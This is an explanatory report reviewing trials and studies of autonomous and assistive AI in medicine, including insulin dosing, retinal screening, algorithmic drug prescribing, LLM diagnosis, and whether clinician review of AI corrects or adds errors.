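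Several safeguards limited the harm the software could do. It had separate instructions for dangerously high or low readings, changed the dose only when patients had reported enough data, and could not exceed a maximum dose. It responded to all 11 mild episodes of low blood sugar by reducing the insulin dose. Clinicians could follow the readings online and changed the rules or the dose for 4 of the 16 patients.

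Sixteen patients are too few to show that the system is safe. None had a severe blood sugar low, but the true risk over eight weeks could still be as high as about 1 in 6. The patients also reported most of the data themselves, and their blood sugar got worse under usual care, which may exaggerate the benefit. Eight weeks is too short to show whether faster control prevents diabetic damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves.

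It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from AI. The AI held the conversation, but fixed rules set the dose, so the same report always produced the same dose. Nayak and colleagues cite several studies in which patients safely adjusted their own insulin, so a printed table and a weekly phone call might have done nearly as well, but the trial had no group that tried this.

The researchers describe the AI's dose changes as autonomous, but they intended it to make them only under rules that a clinician had approved in advance. Approving a rule once and letting software apply it fifty times still transfers a lot of authority to the software, because nobody checks each time whether the rule suits the patient that day.

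Software that learns may not improve on such rules. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomized trials, describes a trial of ABC4D, a program that adapts mealtime insulin doses by learning from similar past meals. Among 33 people with type 1 diabetes, it controlled blood sugar no better than an ordinary dose calculator. Participants accepted only 79% of its recommendations, compared with 94% of the calculator's. Their distrust may have been justified, or it may have hidden some of the program's benefit.

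### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Lasers and injections can often save a patient's sight, but the damage may cause no symptoms until it is advanced. Patients therefore need regular eye exams, which many never have.

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the result. A nurse or assistant in an ordinary doctor's office photographs each eye twice. The software first checks whether the pictures are good enough, then looks for signs of disease such as bleeding and tiny bulges in the blood vessels. If it finds more than mild disease, it recommends referring the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, it recommends another test in 12 months.

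*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the main trial, which enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. Specialists at a separate reading center judged the disease from more detailed images. Compared with their judgments, the software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and it could give a result for 96% of patients. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system.

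About 24% of the patients analyzed had the disease. Among 1,000 such patients, the software would find 209 of the 240 with the disease, miss 31 and refer 71 who did not have it. An unnecessary referral means a trip to the eye clinic. A miss is worse. Missing 13% of cases would be unacceptable in a defibrillator, but this disease usually develops slowly, so another test a year later could still find it.

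A correct referral helps only if the patient goes. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), Wolf, Channa and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI eye exam at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group had the exam, compared with 22% of the referral group. Of the 25 patients whose AI result was abnormal, 16 (64%) then saw an eye specialist. Comparing this with the 22% is a little unfair because these 25 had been told that something might be wrong, but screening is meant to give patients that reason to see a specialist.

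*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy on Referral Service Uptake in a Low-Resource Setting* (Mathenge, Whitestone and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in Rwanda that came closer to measuring the effect of speed. It included 275 patients who needed a referral. About half got the AI's result immediately, and the rest waited three to five days for a person to grade their images. In the AI group, 51.5% went to the eye clinic, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it makes sense that patients are more likely to act on bad news while still talking to a nurse.

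Nearly half of the patients who got an immediate result still did not see a specialist. Both trials counted these visits, but not how many patients were treated or kept their sight. The fully autonomous agent that Zhu and colleagues envisage would also book the follow-up. That might help some patients, but it wouldn't cover the cost of travel or time off work.

### An algorithm that prescribes a drug

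An algorithm called daGOAT uses a statistical model to decide who should get a powerful drug, while the other three systems either follow fixed rules or stop at a referral. Developers at a blood diseases hospital in Tianjin, China, designed it for patients who have had a transplant of blood-forming stem cells. The donor's immune cells can attack the patient's skin, gut and liver. This complication is called graft-versus-host disease, and its severe form is a leading cause of death after these transplants.

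Doctors can suppress the attack with the drug ruxolitinib, but giving it to everyone has risks. It can lower blood counts and make infections more likely. The donor's immune cells also help kill any remaining leukemia, so suppressing them might let the cancer return. It would be better to treat only patients heading for severe disease, if someone could identify them early enough.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic forecasting of severe acute graft-versus-host disease after transplantation*, built the risk score from the records of 584 adults and 45 children. About 16% of the adults had developed severe disease. The score estimates the risk over the next two weeks:

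risk score today = contribution of facts known around the time of the transplant + sum of the contributions of all measurements from the past 14 days

For adults, the score uses 194 variables, including vital signs and blood counts. Each variable's contribution depends on its value and the time since the transplant, because the same blood count can mean different things on day 10 and day 25. The score can also handle missing measurements, which matters because doctors don't order every test every day.

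The score was most accurate on day 23 after the transplant. In repeated tests on the data used to develop it, a patient who went on to have severe disease scored higher than one who did not about 78% of the time. Among 65 later patients the figure was 94%, but that result is uncertain because only about ten of them would have had severe disease. During the first two weeks, simpler models that used only facts known around the time of the transplant did better.

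Two of these results limit how much the drug could help. In the larger test, the highest-scoring sixth of patients had about twice the risk of the others, so most of them would never have developed severe disease. A quarter of the severe adult cases had begun by day 24, which leaves a drug started on day 23 little time to prevent them.

The team then let the algorithm prescribe. Chen, Cao and colleagues published the trial in *Nature Communications* in September 2025 as *Autonomous artificial intelligence prescribing a drug to prevent severe acute graft-versus-host disease*. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) describes it as the only published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing that its authors know of. That description excludes the insulin trial, presumably because clinicians chose the dosing rules in that trial.

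ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Prevention of Severe Acute Graft-versus-host Disease in Adult Patients* describes a trial that enrolled 115 patients. High-risk patients were to take 5 mg of ruxolitinib twice a day and moderate-risk patients half as much, until at least day 60. Low-risk patients got only the usual preventive treatment. If a patient's white blood cells fell to dangerous levels, doctors could halve the dose or stop the drug.

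Doctors and patients were free to change or refuse the prescription, but most accepted it, according to *Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology* (Chen and Gale, 2026), a later commentary by two members of the research team. This shows that a hospital can run such a system, but not that the prescriptions were right. People who join a trial of AI prescribing are probably more willing than most to follow AI. Doctors may also have accepted some prescriptions because they had no good way to tell whether the score was wrong.

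### What the missing control group leaves open

The daGOAT trial had no control group, so the natural comparison is with the hospital's earlier patients. At their rate of 16%, about 18 of 115 patients would develop severe disease, though chance alone could make that anywhere from 11 to 26. Fewer than 11 cases would suggest that something had improved, but the cause would be unclear. The earlier patients had their transplants between 2012 and 2021, and other parts of care may have changed since. Trial patients also had to be well enough to swallow tablets, which may have excluded some of the sickest.

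The same problem applies to each patient. If a woman takes ruxolitinib and stays well, nobody can tell whether the drug protected her or she was never going to get severe disease, so an unnecessary prescription from daGOAT, unlike a wrong insulin dose, can't be distinguished from a successful one.

The team has planned a randomized trial with 438 patients, according to Syfrah (2026), a site that tracks clinical trials. It was due to start in June 2026, with the main results expected after December 2027. Half the patients will get ruxolitinib according to their daGOAT score, and the rest will get standard prevention without it. The researchers will also count deaths and relapses, which should show whether preventing the immune attack lets more cancers return.

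Even this trial may not show that the algorithm is useful. The daGOAT group may do better, but ruxolitinib might have helped just as much if doctors had given it to everyone or chosen the patients themselves. A third group, in which doctors decided who should get the drug, would help settle this.

Speed is also a weak reason to let daGOAT act alone, because a doctor has plenty of time to review each prescription. Collecting a day's data for about 100 patients takes less than half an hour, and the drug is meant to prevent a disease that usually starts days or weeks later.

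Chen and Gale offer a different argument for AI, that people can't weigh so many variables at once. In an earlier study of breast cancer treatment, specialists said they needed 15 facts about a patient to make a recommendation, but an analysis of their choices showed that they used only three or four. This is a good reason to calculate a score, but it makes review harder to defend, because a doctor who can't combine 140 measurements can't check whether the software combined them correctly. She can still refuse the drug for a reason the score may not reflect, such as an infection that started that morning or the patient's fear of side effects.

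Chen and Gale helped run the best-known trial of autonomous prescribing, but they conclude that doctors must approve whatever AI recommends. They also conclude that the most complex systems are safe only when skilled doctors use them.

### Why language models are different

Before each of these systems started, a clinician had done some of the hardest work by diagnosing the heart failure, diabetes or leukemia and deciding that the patient should have the device, drug or test. The machine then made one kind of decision from a short list of options. A defibrillator, for example, can pace, shock or do nothing, and engineers can test all three responses on thousands of recorded rhythms.

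Suppose a woman tells a language model that she has been tired for a month. The cause might be anemia, depression, an underactive thyroid, cancer or caring for a new baby. Nobody has narrowed down the possibilities, so the model has to decide which questions to ask before it has anything to calculate. Researchers can test it on many cases, but not on every possible conversation. Good results in patients with known diabetes are weak evidence of how well a system would do with her.

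The successful systems also depend mostly on measurements, so it matters less if a patient forgets to mention a symptom. The retinal software also uses a neural network, so machine learning itself is not the obstacle. The software works because every patient provides the same four photographs and specialists can agree on what the photographs show.

A narrow system is also easier to correct. MADIT-RIT changed a few defibrillator settings, such as how long the device waited before treating, and then counted the patients who were shocked and those who died. If a language model misses too many cancers, its developers have no comparable setting to adjust. They would have to retrain it or rewrite its instructions, then check whether that had made it worse at something else.

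Regulators had approved few systems of this kind by the end of 2025. One person interviewed by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues knew of only one language-model product approved as a medical device in the European Union. That product looks up answers to questions under a clinician's direct oversight. Another interviewee warned that AI could cause "terrible mistakes" even by writing patients' histories straight into the permanent record.

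Still, a language model could handle the insulin system's conversations with patients. Nayak and colleagues suggest that newer models could make these conversations more engaging while doctors continue to approve the dosing rules. The model would then only need to interpret what patients say, which is much easier than deciding on a treatment. But if it mistook "one fifteen" for "one fifty", the rules would raise the dose of a patient whose blood sugar was already on target. Taking the reading directly from the glucose meter would prevent that mistake.

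## How accurate AI is on real patients, and whether accuracy improves outcomes

A language model that treated patients alone would also have to diagnose them. Researchers have tested models' diagnoses in simulations, on the records of real patients and in working clinics. The results are most impressive in the simulations and least impressive in the clinics, where the AI advised staff rather than acting alone.

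### Simulated patients

Google tested its diagnostic chatbot, AMIE, in 159 text consultations with actors playing patients. Physicians judged its diagnoses more accurate than those of primary care doctors, and the actors rated its conversations more highly.

Microsoft built a different test from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The AI or doctor starts with a short description and must request each further fact or test result from a second program. Microsoft's system, which has a language model play a panel of doctors, solved about four in five cases. Doctors attempted 56 of the cases and solved about one in five, but they had to work without colleagues, reference books or AI tools. A family doctor with a baffling patient would normally look things up or call a specialist, so the gap is weak evidence about the care such a patient would get.

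In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) point out that neither test put anyone under time pressure, because the patients did not get worse and test results came back at once. They therefore connected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to BodyInteract, a training program whose virtual patients get worse if treatment is late. The model saw the screen, listened to the patient's lungs and chose from the same menus as a human player. It played four cases 60 times each: low blood sugar at home, and pneumonia, stroke and heart failure in an emergency department. The researchers compared its runs with more than 14,000 by medical students and one run of each case by an experienced emergency doctor.

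In the three emergency cases, the AI succeeded in 95% of its runs, compared with 89% for the students. Most of the student runs used the stroke case, which was the easiest. If each case counts equally, the students' success rate falls to about 75%. The AI took five minutes on average, compared with eight for the students.

The difference in speed is hard to interpret because separate software clicked the on-screen buttons for the AI, so it did not have to find them. The emergency doctor, though experienced, ran out of time on the heart failure case, which students completed in about half of their runs, so the test must be measuring something besides medical skill. Meincke and colleagues mostly blame the unfamiliar controls for the doctor's result.

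The AI also ordered more tests than the doctor did. In the two emergency cases that the doctor finished, the AI's tests cost an average of $660 per run, compared with $346 for the doctor's. The AI carried out only 22% of the recommended dialogue with the patient, compared with 62% for the students. That may not matter in a simulation that a player can complete without much conversation, but an AI that talked so little to a real patient might miss something important, such as an allergy.

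### Records of real emergencies

The best-known test on real patients is reported in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers gave OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced internal medicine doctors the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston teaching hospital. The AI and the doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses, known as a differential diagnosis, at three points in the patient's stay.

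Two other doctors had established each patient's final diagnosis from the full record, including follow-up visits. They then graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and when asked to guess, they nearly always said they couldn't tell. The table shows how often a list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Decision point | AI (o1) | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
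| Triage by a nurse | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Examination by an emergency doctor | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 82% | 79% | 70% |

The AI's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. At that point it led the better doctor by nine patients out of 76. By the time patients were admitted, the AI was no longer significantly ahead.

The AI worked only from text. It could read a radiologist's report but did not look at the scan, and it could not see whether a patient was gray, sweating or struggling to breathe. The two doctors in the comparison also worked only from text and had not met the patients, so they had less information than the doctors who treated those patients.

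The AI also relied on the work of the people it might replace. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the records included the nurse's note and presumptive diagnosis even at triage, the emergency doctor's reasoning at the second point, and the admitting team's assessment and plan at the third. An AI working alone would have to gather this information itself. This matters less for triage software that a nurse uses than for an AI that replaces both the nurse and the doctor.

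The hospital admitted every patient in the sample, so the study can't show how often the AI would raise a false alarm about someone who could safely go home, or wrongly reassure a patient whom the hospital had also sent home by mistake. Brodeur and colleagues also note that emergency care often depends more on deciding how urgent a case is and what to do immediately than on naming the disease.

They call their experiment a proof of concept and ask for trials in real care. The published title no longer includes the word "superhuman". Brodeur told Fortune (2026) that AI is good at diagnosis but tends to suggest unnecessary tests that could do more harm than good. This fits the high test costs in the simulation.

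### Dangerous diagnoses

A list of possible diagnoses can include the right one and still be unsafe if it omits a dangerous alternative. When a man has chest pain after moving furniture, the most likely cause is a strained muscle, but a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, could kill him within hours. A doctor who lists only "strained muscle" will usually be right but will miss the rare torn aorta.

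Brodeur and colleagues tested whether AI lists the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, using 18 teaching cases in which experts had agreed on those diagnoses. An earlier version of the model, o1-preview, typically listed 92% of them from the triage information, but in a quarter of the cases it listed 62% or fewer. Its results did not differ statistically significantly from those of doctors, so the AI's advantage at finding the right diagnosis did not clearly extend to listing the most dangerous ones.

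In 2025, researchers tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 standardized cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. They revealed each case in steps, and medical students scored the answers against a standard medical manual. The models were good at naming the final diagnosis once they had all the facts, but the study found a more serious weakness at this stage than the previous one did. Every model failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital system where the researchers work.

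Scoring probably explains why this seems to contradict the Boston results, in which the AI did best relative to doctors when information was scarce. In Boston, a list of diagnoses got full marks if it contained the true one, whatever else it left out. A stricter standard would also penalize leaving out serious alternatives. That standard is more relevant to safety, because whoever acts on the list will order tests only for the diseases on it. But the 80% figure doesn't show that doctors would do better, because there are no doctors' scores to compare it with.

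### A trial in Kenyan clinics

Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult, provide much of Kenya's primary care. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi to work with or without an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

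As the officer filled in the patient's record, the software checked the entries and showed a green signal for no problem, yellow for a minor one or red for a critical one. It also gave advice on diagnosis and treatment, which the officer could follow or ignore.

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the visits. When notes were written with AI, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan.

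Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better, which is why Ranji cites the trial. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of them and 2.0% of the control group. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed more advanced care or suffered harm, such as from a missed diagnosis. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group were hospitalized or died.

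These raw percentages may make the AI look slightly worse than it was, because the two groups' patients came from a different mix of clinics. One clinic provided 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group. After the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the clinical officer, the estimate changed direction, to 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI. The true effect could plausibly be from 13 fewer to 1 more. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. With only about 100 failures in each group, a few failures among the missing patients could change the result.

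The trial is good evidence against a large benefit in clinics like these. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller fall. It is weak evidence about safety. The researchers found no serious harm from the AI, but they excluded patients who needed emergency treatment, and a reliable comparison of deaths and hospital stays would require more than 100,000 patients. The clinics already audited their staff regularly, so the AI might help more where care is worse.

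### Reviewers who had seen the patient

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts who read a patient's notes can tell if AI improved the care plan. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, a community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and then wrote a second version after getting comments from a language model. A doctor at the clinic then examined the same patient from scratch, provided the actual treatment, and graded both plans without being told which one came after the AI's comments.

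Health workers using the AI changed their prescriptions for 54% of 660 patients, and in 95% of visits they said it had helped them provide better care. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the AI reduced that share by only about one percentage point. Slightly fewer plans left out a needed medicine, but useless tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

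The researchers also asked senior doctors from a university and teaching hospital to grade the plans for 59 of the patients, using only the written notes. The researchers chose these patients because the clinic doctor had judged the original plan especially harmful or had seen a big difference between the two plans.

| Judgment on the same 59 patients | Original plan | Plan after AI comments |
|---|---|---|
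| Senior doctors reading notes: contains an error | 63% | 48% |
| Senior doctors reading notes: less harmful of the two | 13% | 38% |
| Clinic doctor who saw the patient: contains an error | 93% | 90% |
| Clinic doctor who saw the patient: less harmful of the two | 41% | 34% |

The doctors who read the notes clearly preferred the plans written after the AI's comments, but the doctors who had met the patients did not. A reviewer can't tell from the notes what the health worker forgot to ask, so a plan that fits the notes may still be wrong for the patient.

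The senior doctors may have been right, though. Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI recommended more treatment. The senior doctors had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks, but the clinic doctors may have known that a patient had come about something else and was unlikely to take a new pill every day.

Laboratory tests helped settle the question for three conditions. The AI's comments led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which saved money. But the comments also led them to add 27 anemia tests, of which one (4%) was positive. Because 11% of the screened patients had anemia, the AI did worse than picking patients from that group at random would have. The clinic doctors missed about as many cases of anemia as the health workers did, which suggests that it was hard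 to spot from symptoms. The AI's comments also added 15 tests for urinary infections, of which one was positive.

The AI made nearly four suggestions per patient. About half would have brought the plan closer to the clinic doctor's, and a third would have moved it further away. Abaluck and colleagues then gave the AI the doctor's description of the symptoms instead of the health worker's. Its advice on tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan away from the doctor's, so missing information was only part of the problem. Measuring the AI this way means assuming the doctor was right, which is reasonable but may not always hold.

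Because doctors treated all the patients, the study can't show whether anyone would have recovered sooner with the AI's help. It does show how much the result depends on who does the grading. The Kenyan reviewers also graded written notes, so the better ratings there may partly reflect better notes. The same may be true of the study of 461 online visits that the JAMA article cites.

### How better decisions can leave outcomes unchanged

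Even if the AI in Kenya really did improve the officers' decisions, it could prevent a treatment failure only under certain conditions:

failures prevented = failures under usual care × share caused by a poor decision × share of those decisions the AI would correct × share of corrections that staff follow

About 20 in 1,000 patients had a treatment failure under usual care. Suppose poor decisions caused half of these failures, the AI suggested the right correction for 60% of those decisions, and staff followed half of its corrections. The AI would then prevent 3 failures per 1,000 patients, or about 14 in a group as large as the one in the trial. If the AI had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least that large about one time in three.

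The first number is small because the illnesses were mild. Most of the Kenyan patients had infections or fevers, and 98% avoided treatment failure without AI. A child with a cold will recover even if the treatment plan is mediocre. The same AI could do more good among patients who are likely to get worse, if its advice were as accurate for them.

The officers often did not fully follow the AI's advice either. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 visits in which the AI had shown a red signal. The officers fully followed its advice in 20% of these visits, partly followed it in 57% and ignored it in 23%. The panel rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and thought most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

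Letting the software act alone would double the number of prevented failures in the example above from 3 to 6 per 1,000, but it would also put the bad advice into effect. The panel rated 4% of the red-signal advice as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and reviewers who had examined the patients might have rejected more of it. The Kenyan trial can't show whether the extra benefit would have outweighed the extra harm.

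Reviewers also tend to reward thoroughness. A note that records a full history and advice on when to come back deserves a higher rating than one that reads only "malaria, gave tablets". If both patients have malaria and get the same tablets, they will probably recover equally well. Better notes can still help the next clinician, but two weeks is too short to see that benefit.

Treating high blood pressure can prevent a stroke years later, so a 14-day trial would miss its most important benefit. But in Kenya, the AI did not increase treatment. Among patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 23 of 132 started treatment in the AI group and 36 of 153 in the control group. The difference may be due to chance, but these results give no reason to expect fewer strokes later.

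### Confident errors

Escalating doubtful cases to a clinician works only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Diagnoses that it gives a 90% chance should be correct about nine times in ten.

As their AI worked through a case, Meincke and colleagues repeatedly asked it how likely each of four diagnoses was. In the longer runs, the average probability it gave to the correct diagnosis rose from 66% early on to 78% later. They describe its confidence as well calibrated, although they cite other research in which language models were overconfident.

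An AI that is well calibrated on average can still have a serious weakness. In the three emergency cases, the AI named the wrong main diagnosis in 31 of 180 runs, and 27 of those errors were in the pneumonia case. There it usually chose sepsis, which was fairly harmless because it also recognized the pneumonia and gave antibiotics, oxygen and fluids. But it was right only 55% of the time in this case, compared with 97% in the other two. Students were right 94% of the time in the pneumonia case.

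Suppose a system is 90% confident about each of 100 patients and is right about 90 of them, so its calibration looks perfect. If all ten errors are missed heart attacks in older women who had nausea instead of chest pain, the system would send home the patients who most needed a doctor, despite being 90% confident about each of them. A hospital should therefore check calibration separately for each condition and group of patients.

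### Patients the averages leave out

Overall accuracy can also hide worse performance in a smaller group. If a system is right for 95% of the 800 patients in one group and 70% of the 200 in another, its overall accuracy is 90%. A hospital that looked only at that figure would not see that the error rate is six times as high in the smaller group.

Meincke and colleagues cite a review of 95 articles that found mostly strong performance by language models, along with some bias by gender and ethnicity. Most of the text used to train these models comes from rich countries, so Agweyu and colleagues worry that the models may not suit the diseases, record-keeping and limited supplies of poorer countries. In their trial, the AI's effect did not clearly vary with age or sex, but only 136 of the patients they analyzed were over 55. The Boston study used a single teaching hospital and did not test whether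 accuracy differed between groups of patients.

These gaps weaken the argument that AI should decide alone where doctors are scarce, because the patients who would gain most from it often differ from those it was trained and tested on.

### Newer models

Developers have since released better models than the ones these studies used. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and the Kenyan trial used a May 2025 version of GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues say their result is a benchmark for its time, not a fixed limit on what AI can do.

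The *Science* paper shows how quickly some abilities have improved. On the same 70 difficult cases, GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis or a very close one 73% of the time, compared with 89% for o1-preview. On five cases about how to manage a patient, the typical score was 42% for GPT-4, 89% for o1-preview and 34% for doctors using ordinary references. But o1-preview was not significantly better than GPT-4 at listing the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, or on a set of six older diagnostic cases. Those comparisons were small, so there may have been a real improvement that they were unable to detect. Still, a hospital can't assume that a model that is better at diagnosing difficult cases will also miss fewer emergencies.

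Better reasoning by AI models should reduce the share of their suggestions that are wrong. It will help less when nobody has examined the patient properly, when the clinic has run out of the right drug, or when the patient would have recovered anyway. A new model therefore needs its own trial, and a model that acts alone needs to be tested acting alone, with doctors ready to step in.

Such a trial can be much smaller if researchers choose patients who are likely to get worse. To detect a one-quarter reduction in treatment failures, it would need roughly 11,000 patients in each group if treatment fails in 2% of patients under usual care, as in Kenya, but only about 900 if it fails in 20%. The smaller trial would also expose fewer people to an unproven system, although its mistakes could do each of them more harm.

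## Whether a clinician's review corrects or adds errors

If doctors can overrule a model, patients are exposed to the mistakes of both. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* refers to a "fundamental theorem" of informatics, that a person and a computer together outperform either alone. Most experiments contradict this theorem. If it were always true, the only argument against review would be the time it takes.

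### The better of the two alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI did it alone, and how well they did it together. The researchers compared the combined performance with that of whichever did better alone.

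To compare different tasks on one scale, the researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g). People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, which means that the average combined result was better than about 74% of the results people got by themselves. But the combination fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), so on average it would have been better to use only that one.

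The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Emanuel and his co-authors rely on the second result to argue that doctors should stop checking an AI that outperforms them.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with earlier experiments that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

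| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

An AI judging whether 100 hotel reviews were real or fake made 27 errors, and people who could overrule it ended up with 31. With 100 bird photographs, people who could overrule the AI cut the errors from 27 to 10. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one is unlikely to notice when the AI gets one wrong.

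The comparison is demanding because the researchers identified the better performer after seeing the results, whereas a hospital has to choose in advance. In the bird-identification task, someone who wrongly assumed that the AI was better and removed the people would have lowered accuracy from 90% to 73%.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the same team's earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract results from 420 papers. People and AI working together beat people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, they fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone. The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. Still, the pattern matches the earlier analysis, though the two share very few studies. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different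 parts of the task, which suggests that a doctor might add more by deciding whether to treat than by checking the AI's dose calculation.

Clinical studies have had similar results. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 52 of them in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians working with AI rarely outperform both clinicians alone and AI alone. Clinicians benefited more from looking at the case and the AI's output together than one after the other. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also reported what they call preliminary evidence that clinicians using language models did not always outperform the models alone.

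### Few experiments resemble a live order

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a doctor would under an approval rule. But many participants were students or paid online workers, and the tasks included judging hotel reviews and identifying birds.

Few studies have tested decisions about treatment. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, found that most of the evidence concerned diagnostic interpretation. Researchers usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. There are therefore probably very few experiments in which a clinician checked live treatment orders while a real patient waited.

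It is hard to say which way the use of written cases biases the results. A doctor checking a real order can phone the patient or repeat a blood test, so she may catch errors that nobody could find in a written case. But she may also have 80 more orders waiting, and so miss errors that someone in an experiment, with perhaps six cases and an hour to review them, could catch.

A doctor also has more time to learn the system's tendencies. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and argues that the meta-analysis reached its pessimistic conclusion because the experimenters gave too little attention to learning. After a year with the same software, a doctor might know that it tends to overtreat frail patients. But she would learn this only if she found out what happened to the patients whose treatment she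 changed, and hospitals often don't tell her.

### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

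The table applies the radiologists' results to 1,000 mammograms, assuming that the AI is wrong about 300 of them, the same error rate as in the last 40.

| Radiologists | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | AI errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 59 | 142 | 383 |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 74 | 131 | 357 |
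| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 137 | 124 | 287 |

Used alone, the AI would make 300 errors. Only the very experienced radiologists reduced that number, and only slightly. They missed more than half of the AI's errors and rejected nearly a fifth of its correct ratings, so they trusted it both too much and too little. If the AI were wrong about only 100 mammograms and the radiologists behaved the same way, even the very experienced group would roughly double the number of errors. However, the scale has several categories, and some of these errors would be small disagreements that made no difference to the patient.

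Doctors using language models have a similar problem. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomized trial in Pakistan. The 44 participating doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

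*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors who got error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who got some flawed advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the flawed-advice group. After adjustment, the gaps were 14 percentage points for reasoning and 18 for first-choice diagnosis.

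These averages cover all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, doctors given flawed advice must still have made the right diagnosis on the other three roughly 54% to 62% of the time, despite the wrong advice. But doctors soon notice when an AI is wrong half the time, and they might be less careful with one that is nearly always right. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether these doctors would have done better by themselves.

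*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) seems to show doctors trusting wrong advice less often. Three US physicians judged answers to 315 cases, mostly from medical exams and textbooks. The answers came from OpenAI's o3 with tools such as web search and medical calculators, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o. The physicians "trusted" 23.9% of the tool-using model's wrong answers and "distrusted" 4.6% of its right ones.

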